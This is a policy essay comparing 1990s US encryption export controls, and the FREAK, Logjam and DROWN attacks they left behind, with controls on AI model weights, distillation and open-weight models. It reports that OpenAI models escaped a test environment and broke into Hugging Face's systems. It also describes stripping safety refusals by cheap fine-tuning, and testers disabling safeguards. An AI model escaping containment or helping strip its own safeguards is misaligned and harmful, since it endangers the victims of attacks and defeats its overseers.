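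The remaining limits could still delay the spread of strong encryption, but they were now much less useful for pushing companies toward products whose data the police could read. They were also becoming more expensive as online business grew. Gore had called for a review of the policy within a year, and officials announced the result exactly one year later, on 16 September 1999.

The failure of key recovery therefore best explains why the government gave way in 1999 rather than 1996, and commercial demand and the threat of legislation best explain why it gave way so completely. This judgment rests mostly on timing, because officials worked out the policy in private over two years. When a reporter asked Hamre whether corporate pressure had caused the change, he said no and blamed the complexity of the old rules. But much of that complexity came from exemptions officials had added, one industry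 at a time, to satisfy companies that wanted to sell abroad.

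## What did the controls achieve, and what did they cost?

The controls probably delayed strong encryption in ordinary software abroad by a few years. Major governments and determined individuals encrypted their messages anyway, and nobody outside the agencies can say how much intelligence the delay preserved. The controls also weakened the software that Americans used at home, and they left weak settings in web software that researchers were still finding new ways to attack in 2016, long after the rules had ended.

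### Evidence that the controls slowed encryption

Officials had hoped only to slow the spread of strong encryption. The National Research Council's committee judged the controls by that goal in 1996 and concluded that they had had a "nontrivial impact in retarding the use of cryptography worldwide". The committee reasoned that the controls had clearly limited foreign sales of American products with encryption, which was the industry's main complaint, and that very few foreign companies had filled the gap with encryption built into everyday programs. It also noted that American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, so holding back their products affected a large part of the market.

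Netscape's browser gives a rough idea of the delay. By February 1996 Americans could buy a boxed copy with 128-bit encryption, but US rules did not let American companies sell products of that strength to the general public abroad until January 2000. People abroad who relied on American browsers therefore waited about four years longer than Americans, though anyone who installed a foreign add-on such as SafePassage had a shorter wait.

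The committee also asked whether the controls had kept strong encryption from the people whose messages the NSA wanted to read. The controls could not keep it from the major powers, which had their own ciphers. The committee expected large corporations and rich governments to build their own systems more often than small companies and poorer governments. The latter had to rely on what they could buy, so the delay was most useful against them. Its value depended on how much the NSA needed to know about them, and the committee published no estimate of that.

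### Why the delay is hard to measure

Defenders of the controls pointed out that few businesses abroad used encryption and that much of the traffic the agencies intercepted was unencrypted. But few Americans used encryption either, although the law let them use any kind. The committee thought the controls and a general lack of interest in security were probably both responsible, but it could not separate their effects.

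The controls officially applied only to exports, but software companies often sold the same weakened product in the United States and abroad, so the controls held back encryption at home too. Comparing Americans with foreigners would therefore miss any delay that affected both groups.

Encryption spread slowly on the web after the main controls ended in 2000, which suggests that they had not been the biggest obstacle to its use. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) reports a March 2015 scan of the million most popular web domains. About 539,000 offered HTTPS, the encrypted form of a web connection, so nearly half still offered visitors no encryption fifteen years after the main controls ended.

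One reason for the later growth was former contractor Edward Snowden's 2013 leak of NSA documents. Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, recalls in *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s* (2024) that technology companies, embarrassed by evidence that they had cooperated with the agency, added strong encryption to phones and used HTTPS more widely. Most web pages now load over encrypted connections.

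This history suggests that low demand held encryption back more than the export rules did. It does not show that the rules had no effect, because a count of websites does not measure how strong their encryption was. In 1997, a shop that encrypted its foreign customers' orders usually had to use 40-bit keys, which were easily broken.

### What the NSA did with the time

A delay helps an intelligence agency only if the agency uses the time to find other sources of information. According to Whittaker, the NSA set up a program called BULLRUN in 2000, the year the main controls ended. The program sought data from technology companies and, when it could not get that data, looked for ways to undermine encryption. She repeats an allegation that the agency paid RSA, whose ciphers the 1992 export agreement had covered, $10 million to put a weakness into software it sold.

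There is more detailed evidence about virtual private networks (VPNs), which companies use to send traffic between offices through an encrypted channel. NSA documents that the German magazine *Der Spiegel* published describe a system for decrypting VPN traffic, with a target of recovering 100,000 keys an hour. Adrian and colleagues suggested how such a system could work. About two-thirds of the VPN servers they tested used the same 1,024-bit prime number to agree on keys. An agency could spend perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars on one calculation for that prime, then quickly work out each connection's key. The NSA could have afforded this, since the budget for American code-breaking and related work was $10.5 billion in 2012.

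Adrian and colleagues acknowledged that the NSA might have used another method, such as planting software on the VPN devices. Either way, the agency was reading some encrypted traffic in bulk more than a decade after it lost the export limits. There is no public evidence that it needed the extra years it gained in the 1990s to do this.

### Weaker software at home

Americans could buy separate encryption programs of any strength, but most used the encryption built into their other software and rarely changed the settings. The export rules therefore affected them through the versions that companies chose to distribute most widely.

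Netscape's browser is the clearest example. The free version had only 40-bit encryption, even for Americans, because foreigners could download it too. Downloading it was so much more convenient than buying the boxed version, which had stronger encryption, that the weak version became far more common in the United States.

Microsoft planned something similar for its operating system Windows NT 4.0, which had a socket for interchangeable encryption modules. It got permission to export the system with that socket and shipped the same 40-bit module to every country. Americans could replace the module with a stronger one, but the National Research Council's committee expected that many would not.

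The export rules also damaged identity checks, which they were supposed to leave alone. Kerberos used the same DES code to check identities and to hide messages, so distributors who stripped out that code to comply with the law also disabled the identity checks. Another company told the committee that it had removed all the cryptography from a product, including the identity checks, because it expected trouble with the export rules. The committee found that many companies had not heard of the exemption for identity checks or did not believe it would work.

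Companies had a financial reason to sell one weak version both in the United States and abroad. Writing a second version with a longer key cost relatively little, but marketing, manufacturing and supporting two products cost much more, especially for a database program that had to run on 50 kinds of computer. A company could justify a separate American version only if enough Americans asked for strong encryption, and few did. The committee called the result a "lowest common denominator".

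The FBI also told the committee in December 1995 that the controls had quite possibly reduced how many encryption products Americans bought and how fast those products spread. The committee considered this harmful to Americans' security, but it helped the FBI, which worried that encryption would hinder wiretaps.

### Delays for American companies abroad

The rules also made it harder for American companies to protect themselves abroad. In one case, intruders at a multinational's customer support office in China apparently copied paper documents and computer files. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but the office belonged to a Chinese company, so it did not easily qualify for the exception for American-controlled firms. Another company wanted to use its own strong encryption to communicate with its foreign offices. Its government contacts promised quick approval, but the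 company was still waiting more than a year later.

Small companies suffered more than large ones because they had no export lawyers, and the committee thought they were the most likely to leave encryption out altogether. But large companies changed their designs too. One avoided a modular design, which is normally good engineering, because officials might object that a customer could swap in stronger encryption.

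Most of these cases came from companies that wanted looser rules, but those companies had no obvious reason to invent their own security problems. Almost every industry representative who spoke to the committee also complained about slow and unpredictable decisions.

### Why the weak modes survived

Under the export rules, foreign customers' browsers supported only weak encryption, but an American online shop wanted to use strong encryption with its American customers. The designers of SSL, the system that encrypts web connections, therefore included both. At the start of each connection, the browser sent a list of the methods it supported and the server picked one. TLS, the successor to SSL, still included the weak methods when it became a standard in 1999.

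After the rules changed, new software no longer needed the weak encryption methods. Browser makers stopped offering them, but many servers still accepted them. Server operators were usually advised to support every method to avoid turning visitors away, and an old method that no modern browser used seemed harmless.

In 2015 and 2016, researchers found three attacks, FREAK, Logjam and DROWN, that exploited the weakened encryption still supported by some software. Together, they covered every kind of encryption that the rules had weakened.

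### How an attacker could force a weak connection

FREAK was the first. Karthikeyan Bhargavan and others at INRIA in Paris, Microsoft Research and the Spanish institute IMDEA discovered it, and Green (2015) explained it to the public in *Attack of the week*. Suppose an attacker controls a café's wireless network, and a customer uses a vulnerable browser on it.

1. The browser sends the bank's server a list of strong methods. The attacker intercepts the list and replaces it with a request for export-grade RSA.
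2. The server still accepts that method. It replies with a temporary 512-bit public key, and signs it with its permanent key to prove that it is genuine.
3. The attacker passes on the reply, altered so that the server appears to have chosen an ordinary strong method. The browser should reject the short key, which it never asked for, but a programming mistake lets it through.
4. The browser uses the short key to encrypt the secret from which both sides will calculate their shared key. The attacker has already factored the short key, so he can read the secret.
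5. Each side sends a final check to make sure that nobody has altered the earlier messages. The attacker now knows the shared key and forges both checks.

The customer sees a normal secure connection while the attacker reads or changes everything that passes through it.

The fourth step depends on factoring a 512-bit number in advance. In 1999 that took a team with hundreds of computers seven months. By 2015 it took a few hours and about $100 of rented computing. The attacker rarely had to hurry, because most servers created one export key at startup and reused it until the next restart. According to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015), researchers broke the key of the NSA's website and were able to insert content into its pages, though this gave them no access to the agency's network.

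Logjam, which Adrian and colleagues published two months after FREAK, worked in much the same way against Diffie and Hellman's 1976 key-agreement method. The two sides agree on a large prime number and exchange values calculated from it. An eavesdropper must solve a hard mathematical problem to find the resulting key, but most of the calculation depends only on the prime. Export rules had limited the prime to 512 bits, and 82 percent of vulnerable sites used the same one. After a week of calculation on that prime, Adrian and colleagues could break each connection in about a minute.

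Logjam worked without a mistake in the browser because the server's signature did not cover the name of the method the server had chosen. The browser therefore could not tell an export-grade reply from an ordinary reply with an unusually short prime. Browser makers could defend their users only by refusing short primes, but most popular browsers then accepted 512-bit primes, and Safari accepted primes as short as 16 bits.

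### DROWN and the old version of SSL

DROWN left the victim's connection unchanged and relied on SSLv2, a 1995 version of SSL that Netscape replaced within about a year and that experts had long considered insecure. The attacker records many modern connections in which the browser has used the server's public key to encrypt a secret. He then slightly alters one of these encrypted secrets and sends it to the same server in an SSLv2 connection, using an export method with only 40 secret bits. By trying all the 40-bit keys, he can tell whether the altered message was properly formed when the server decrypted it. Each result reveals a little about the original secret.

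After about 40,000 such attempts, the attacker can decrypt roughly one in 900 of the recorded connections. The researchers who found the attack did this in under eight hours with about $440 of rented computing. A bug in OpenSSL made many servers vulnerable to a faster version that took under a minute on one PC.

A website could be vulnerable even if its own server no longer accepted SSLv2. Many organizations used the same key for their website and their mail server, so an attacker could send altered messages to the mail server instead. According to *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian 2016), about 17 percent of HTTPS servers accepted SSLv2, but 33 percent were vulnerable to DROWN.

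### How many servers were vulnerable

The researchers scanned the internet when they announced each attack. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) measured FREAK. The second row of figures covers servers with a certificate that browsers accept as proof of a site's identity.

| | FREAK, March 2015 | Logjam, May 2015 | DROWN, March 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS sites among the million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.4% | 25% |
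| HTTPS servers with a trusted certificate | 36.7% | 3.4% | 22% |
| All HTTPS servers | 26.3% | Not reported | 33% |

Operators fixed FREAK quickly. The share of trusted servers that accepted export-grade RSA fell from 36.7 percent to 6.5 percent in a week, and to 1.8 percent a year later. A week after the announcement, Durumeric and colleagues' list of vulnerable sites still included those of the US Senate, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the researchers' own university, Michigan. DROWN lasted longer, with 28 percent of all HTTPS servers still vulnerable almost four weeks after its announcement.

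These figures count vulnerable servers and are weak evidence of how many people were harmed. A FREAK attacker also needed the victim to have a vulnerable browser and needed control of the victim's connection. DROWN's discoverers had no reason to believe anyone had used the attack before they announced it.

The export rules were only one cause of these weaknesses. Programmers wrote the bug behind FREAK, and operators left obsolete methods switched on for 15 years. In 2005, five years after the controls ended, Apache, a popular program for running websites, added the 512-bit prime that most Logjam targets used. SSLv2 also had serious faults unrelated to exports. But without the rules, developers would have had little reason to put 512-bit keys and 40-bit ciphers in web software that already had stronger ones. Adrian argues that FREAK would never have existed if the government had lifted the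 rules before designers drafted SSL's third version, which came out in 1996.

The weakness was meant for the NSA to exploit, but by 2015 anyone with $100 could use part of it. Officials could end the export rules with a notice in the Federal Register, but they could not remove the weak encryption methods from millions of servers.

### Did ending the controls bring privacy?

Whittaker calls the end of the controls "an important win" but argues that its legacy was to "trade privacy for encryption", because companies went on to collect far more information about people than governments had ever been able to. Most histories treat the end of the controls as a victory for privacy.

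Whittaker's explanation begins with the Clinton administration's plans for online business. In 1997 the administration published a framework that endorsed advertising as a way to pay for the internet and put no limits on how companies tracked their customers. Two years later it freed strong encryption, which companies needed to make customers and investors trust online commerce. Companies then decided where to use it. They quickly adopted SSL, which protects a card number on its way to a shop, but large email providers never made PGP a standard feature, and PGP would have stopped them from reading their customers' messages. She quotes the scholar Sarah Myers West, who described the result as an internet "safe for companies, but not for people".

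Whittaker argues that the government also benefited, because it could ask companies for the data they had collected. In a Nebraska case she mentions, Meta gave the police unencrypted Facebook messages that became key evidence against a woman who had helped her daughter end a pregnancy. Whittaker suspects that officials gave up the encryption controls partly because they expected to get information this way, though she admits she has "no hard proof".

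Daniel Bernstein, who had sued the government over the controls, replied that October in a blog post, *The sins of the 90s* (Bernstein, 2024). According to an AI-generated summary of the post, he objects that Whittaker never shows how freer encryption caused corporate surveillance. He says companies and governments had collected and shared personal data for most of the 20th century, and companies had their own financial reasons to do so. Facebook's early connections were unencrypted, so he argues that strong encryption can hardly explain its growth. He also denies that campaigners ignored corporate threats, and worries that the supposed trade-off will discourage people from acting against surveillance.

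Bernstein's account of the causes is more convincing. Americans could already shop with 128-bit encryption in 1996, and the government exempted banks and online merchants abroad before it freed sales to the public. Online commerce, and the tracking that came with it, could therefore have grown even if the remaining controls had stayed. Whittaker does not say that the government should have kept them, and she thinks the outcome would have been worse if it had imposed a system with a back door.

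Her narrower point is harder to dispute. SSL hides a message from everyone except the company at the other end, so the company can still read it, sell what it learns or hand it to the police. Only end-to-end encryption, in which nobody but the sender and the recipient has the key, prevents that. Ending the export controls allowed companies to offer it but did not require them to. Signal offers it, so Whittaker has an interest in the argument. But her account helps explain why the loss of intelligence that officials feared in the 1990s is so hard to find in the record. The agencies could often get from companies what they could no longer read in transit.

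## How far do AI model weights resemble encryption software?

Model weights are almost as easy to copy as encryption software was, and nobody can recall a copy once it is out. But weights are much harder to make, and the best ones need expensive computers to run, so governments have points of control that they lacked in the 1990s. The leading American companies also keep their best weights secret, whereas anyone could look up a good cipher. Other companies, however, most of them Chinese, publish weights that trail the best secret ones by only a few months. Anyone who downloads those weights can remove the safeguards and use the model to attack other people.

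### What a weights file contains

A language model turns text into numbers, then multiplies and adds them many times to predict the next piece of a word. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. A toy model with the inputs 2 and 3 and the weights 0.5 and −1 would calculate 2 × 0.5 + 3 × (−1) = −2. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly makes small changes to them to improve the predictions.

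The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, also called parameters. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the description that comes with the download, the model has 93 layers and uses about 104 billion of its weights for any one piece of text.

A weights file is data rather than a program, so a user needs separate software, such as the free vLLM, to read the weights and do the arithmetic. A programmer can learn how a program works by reading its source code, but reading a model's trillions of numbers reveals almost nothing, so weights are closer to object code in this respect. Users can still change a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little more on their own examples.

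Publishing weights also gives away less than publishing source code did. In *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture, Lambert (2026) distinguishes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from open-source models, which also come with the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases included the full data recipe. A reader of PGP's source code could rebuild the program, but someone who downloads Kimi K3 cannot repeat the training that produced it.

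### Three and a half hours, or a billion pages

Kimi K3's weights fill 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), which would take about three and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit line. Moonshot stores most of the model's 2.8 trillion weights in about half a byte each.

Kimi K3's weights are about 390,000 times as large as PGP 5.0's zipped source code, which was about four megabytes. Connection speeds have increased only about 35,000-fold. PGP took about 19 minutes to download on a 28.8-kilobit modem, a common home connection in the mid-1990s, while Kimi K3 takes roughly ten times as long on a fast line today. The weights can be copied just as exactly as the source code. The cloud company Hyperstack downloaded the 96 parts of the file and checked them byte for byte on four machines.

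Model weights would be much harder to export on paper than PGP was. The books that took PGP 5.0 abroad legally had about 6,000 pages. Printing a byte takes two characters in the usual notation, so at 3,000 characters a page the 2.8-terabyte version of Kimi K3 would fill nearly two billion pages. The actual file is smaller and would fill about one billion, or two million volumes the size of PGP's. The fastest people scanning PGP corrected 50 pages an hour, and at that rate one person working day and night would need about 2,400 years. Even a printed pattern a hundred times denser would leave ten million pages.

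Published or stolen weights are therefore about as hard to control as PGP was, except that nobody can use the book exemption. Secret weights are easier to control because an AI company can keep them on its own computers and sell only the answers, whereas Netscape had to give each foreign customer a copy of its browser, which could be pirated. A thief would also have to move more than a terabyte out of the company's network, which is easier to notice than a file that fits on three floppy disks.

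### Secrets, leaks and thefts

By the time the export rules became controversial, a foreign programmer could find everything needed for strong encryption in a library. Some AI model designs are public too. Moonshot describes Kimi K3's design in detail, and the makers of vLLM had to understand it well enough to run the model on the day of its release. But a design is of limited use without the weights, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do not publish the weights of their best models. The government therefore still has something to protect, which makes control easier than it was for encryption.

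A secret file can leak, though, and a single leak may be enough to end control over it. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. Lambert's timeline of important open-weight models starts with LLaMA, even though Meta had meant to restrict who received it. Meta published the next version, Llama 2, openly that July. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a compressed copy of one of its models.

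Both companies had already given the weights to outsiders. No one has publicly confirmed a theft of the most advanced weights from a leading American company's computers, although a successful thief would have good reason to keep quiet. The best-known criminal case involved other secrets. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for passing AI trade secrets to two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Secrecy has so far held better than the rule against exporting PGP, which failed within days of the program's release.

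### The cost of an equivalent

The Australian programmer Eric Young rewrote Netscape's encryption mostly outside his working hours. Nobody could train a leading AI model that way. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate that the cost of the most advanced models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and note that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run them. Most governments could not match these resources.

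The high cost of developing advanced AI models should make them much easier to control than encryption, but it only limits the number of competitors. A few well-funded companies are enough to undermine the controls if they publish their models' weights. In the 1990s, foreign firms sold hundreds of encryption products but had no office software with encryption to rival Microsoft's. Today, a customer who cannot get the best American model can download a general-purpose open-weight model instead. How good a replacement it is depends on how far open-weight models trail the best American ones.

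### How far behind open-weight models are

The latest general measurement of how far open-weight models trail closed ones is Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026). For each open-weight model, he looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on an index of AI ability. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

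Cyberattacks are a better test of what governments fear. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared models on tests of single hacking skills and on a simulated attack against a company's network. The best open-weight model tested, the Chinese GLM-5.2, trailed the frontier by four months on the single skills and by almost seven on the simulated attack. Open models released in the first nine months of 2025 had trailed by six to ten months.

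| Who measured | Open-weight model | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Single hacking skills | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3, at release in July | General ability | 95 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, at release on 4 November | General ability | 64 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December | General ability | 93 days |
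| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, on 3 December | General ability | 177 days |

The research group Epoch AI found a similar average of four months on its own index of general ability since January 2026.

Kimi K3 came out too late for AISI's comparison, so the institute tested it separately with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before the weights were released. In one test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2. But it never achieved the most serious result, running its own code on the target. The strongest closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

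The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times. The network had no defenders. The testers had also switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less help from those models than these scores suggest.

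These results show a bigger gap in hacking than in general ability, but they come from a model that Moonshot has since replaced. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so public tests probably overstate how capable open models are.

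Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the true gap longer. Even so, a lead of three to ten months is short compared with the roughly four years that export rules kept 128-bit encryption out of the standard American browser abroad.

### Distillation, the new way to rewrite code abroad

In distillation, a company sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but a competitor can do it too, because distillation doesn't require the strong model's weights.

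In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, claimed that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model, using export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand (Stout, *Open Models, Closed Minds*, 2026). OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation in September (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

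That month the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies described distillation as the core of the companies' strategy and claimed that it greatly shortened development and cut its cost. The companies allegedly used chains of resellers, known as transfer stations, to get around American firms' bans on Chinese customers.

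Most of this evidence comes from competitors and from a government with a stake in the dispute. TechRadar reported that the Chinese embassy in Washington had earlier denied such accusations and said that Beijing valued intellectual property. The accusers have shown fairly well that someone collected the answers on a large scale, but not how much of Kimi K3's ability came from them. In Moonshot's own results, Kimi K3 beats Fable 5 on several tests, including one of finding obscure facts on the web (91.2 against 88.0). Imitation alone can't easily explain those results, though Moonshot chose which tests to publish.

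Distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking, as The Decoder suggested. The public versions of American models have safeguards that block many hacking requests, so a competitor would find fewer useful answers to copy. If this explanation is right, the safeguards also make it harder for competitors to copy the models' hacking skills.

Distillation is easier to interrupt than rewriting code was. Young worked from published material, and Netscape had no way to stop him. A distiller has to keep querying the original model, so its owner can look for suspicious accounts and close them. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Moonshot switched to Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. Blocking access therefore has some effect, but it works poorly unless every leading company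 does it. Kratsios has argued that companies that depend on distillation will lose ground as detection improves. A rule that protects only the weights file would not prevent distillation, because the distiller doesn't need the file.

### The computers needed to run a model

PGP ran on ordinary home computers, including the Amiga and the Atari, while Kimi K3 needs a data center machine. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the model barely fits on a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and needs at least 16 of the older B200 chips. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips to serve many users efficiently, according to Hyperstack's guide to the model. Control is easier because a government can count and track these chips in a way it never could with PCs.

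The advantage is smaller than it looks for three reasons. First, a person without such a machine can rent time on someone else's. AISI estimated that, at the developers' list prices, one long attempt at its simulated network would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the Chinese DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed Claude models it tested. Second, hardware requirements fall quickly. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a Stanford estimate that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Third, people can already run smaller or compressed models on their own computers with free tools, out of sight of any cloud company.

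A company that rents out chips, however, can see who its customers are, which is more than the NSA could learn about somebody who ran PGP at home. The chips are also concentrated in a few places. Gomes cites a study that found public cloud centers in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the specialized chips that AI uses.

### How quickly a model goes out of date

Strong encryption stays secure for a long time. Under Moore's law, PGP's 128-bit key from 1994 would now protect a message about as well as a 107-bit key did then, still far above the 75 bits that Blaze and colleagues recommended for protection against an intelligence agency. Once PGP had spread, the government could not wait for it to become obsolete.

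Models become outdated within months. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights and released its successor 100 days later. Raschka's measure of the gap also grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's rose from 64 to 93 days in 29 days. A thief who stole the best weights would have an average model a year later, unless he could afford to keep training it. A single leak therefore does less lasting damage to a control policy than the Usenet posting of PGP did.

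A model does not get worse when a better one appears. If today's open-weight model can break into a badly defended network, it will still be able to do so next year if the network has not changed. Against such attacks, a control gives defenders time to repair the weaknesses. AISI gives this as a reason to track the gap between closed and open-weight models, since defenders who have the best closed models can find and fix flaws before similar models become available without safeguards. In the 1990s the NSA had years to prepare in this way.

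### Removing the safeguards

In the 1990s it was the government that wanted limits built into encryption software, such as the fixed 40-bit keys of the 1992 agreement, and PGP had no such limit to remove.

AI companies add safeguards of their own. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter the questions and answers, watch for misuse and ban customers. Only the trained refusals remain when someone downloads the weights, and they are easy to undo. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues broke the safety training of one of OpenAI's closed models by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. They did the same to Meta's open-weight Llama 2. Closed models are therefore also vulnerable if the company lets customers fine-tune them, but the company can inspect the examples or withdraw the service, which nobody can do with a downloaded copy.

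Testers often do not need to remove a model's safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the British and American tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers asked again. Control is harder than in the 1990s in one important way, because one skilled person can remove the refusals from a model's weights and publish the altered copy for everyone else. In the 1990s, a government could let a weak version of a program go abroad and expect most people to use it as it came, since few changed the settings.

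### Who benefits and who is at risk

Encryption protects both the sender and the recipient of a message. The FBI and the NSA feared indirect harm, because encryption could hide evidence of a crime but not cause the crime itself. Models have protective uses too. AISI lists benefits of open weights including privacy, because the user's data can stay on site, and safety research that requires access to the weights. Stout, who opposes export controls on models, argues that only cheap local models could provide phishing detection for billions of devices.

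A model can also be used to attack people who have never heard of it by finding flaws in their software, which a cipher cannot do. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page carried a report that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. Firefox's developers had published the fixes so that others could inspect them, and the model used them to identify the flaws.

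Officials therefore have a stronger reason to restrict weights than they had for encryption, but a restriction would also take defensive tools away from some of the people under attack. In July 2026 several of OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company whose website hosts most open-weight models. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face used open-weight models to fend them off. Udinmwen (2026), in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*, identified GLM-5.2 as the model that helped contain the attack and noted that Washington was then considering a ban on open-weight AI.

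## What happened when governments put export controls on AI models?

The United States has tried twice since January 2025 to control exports of AI models, and China has proposed similar controls. The US government abandoned its first attempt, a general rule on unpublished weights, in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The second, a letter in June 2026, barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, and the government withdrew the order after 18 days. In October 2026 China published draft export limits on its largest models and told exporters to register in the meantime. Neither government has tried to control weights that anyone can already download.

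### The Framework for AI Diffusion

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Under its earlier name, the Bureau of Export Administration, BIS had issued the encryption rules of 1996 and 2000. The framework expanded existing controls on advanced AI chips and added a control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". Closed-weight models are those whose weights the developer keeps secret.

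The new category covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, such as single additions or multiplications. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, would take about 3,200 years to do that many, and 10,000 such chips would take 116 days. A company can estimate the number before it starts training, so it would have known by then whether it would need a license to send the weights abroad.

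According to the law firm Thompson Hine (2025), the rule was meant to balance national security against the responsible spread of AI. BIS sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips with few limits. Countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, were to get neither the chips nor the weights. All other countries, including India, Poland and Switzerland, could buy a limited quantity of chips.

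If a Polish bank had wanted to run an American company's best model on its own computers, to keep its customers' data on site, the company would have needed a license to export the weights. If the bank had instead sent its questions to the company's servers in Virginia, the control would not have applied, because no weights would have crossed the border. The leading American companies already sold access to their best models without releasing the weights, so this part of the framework would have cost them few sales. The encryption rules, by contrast, had restricted the product that software companies wanted to sell.

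BIS left published weights out of the rule, judging that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. It also left out closed models less powerful than the best published one, so the control would have shrunk as open models improved. In the 1990s the State Department could ignore what foreign buyers could get elsewhere, but this rule took into account which models were already published. Open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only a few months in 2026, so the control would have covered little besides the newest models.

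Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) explains that the rule took effect at once, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025. BIS gave them a year for a few provisions. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework, arguing that it burdened American companies and offended dozens of friendly countries by putting them in the second tier. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement. No company had to apply for a license under the new category, so the framework provides no evidence of how well a control on secret weights would work.

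### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public in the second week of June 2026. Fable was a limited version of the more advanced Mythos 5, which the company offered to only a few customers because it feared the model's hacking ability, according to AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026). Within days the government had intervened:

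- **12 June:** Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signs a letter requiring Anthropic to get a license before it exports or transfers either model, or gives any foreign person access to one. That night, a Friday, Anthropic disables both models for every customer.
- **26 June:** The department exempts specific trusted partners.
- **30 June:** Lutnick writes to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that a license is "no longer required".
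- **1 July:** Anthropic restores access, with added safeguards.

The order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, and Fortune (2026) reported that it included Anthropic's own foreign employees. A similar rule in the 1990s treated explaining controlled technical data to a foreign colleague in Boston as an export. But Anthropic served the public worldwide and could not sort its users by nationality. An email address and a payment card don't show a customer's citizenship, and one business account can serve thousands of employees. The company therefore shut out Americans too, to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

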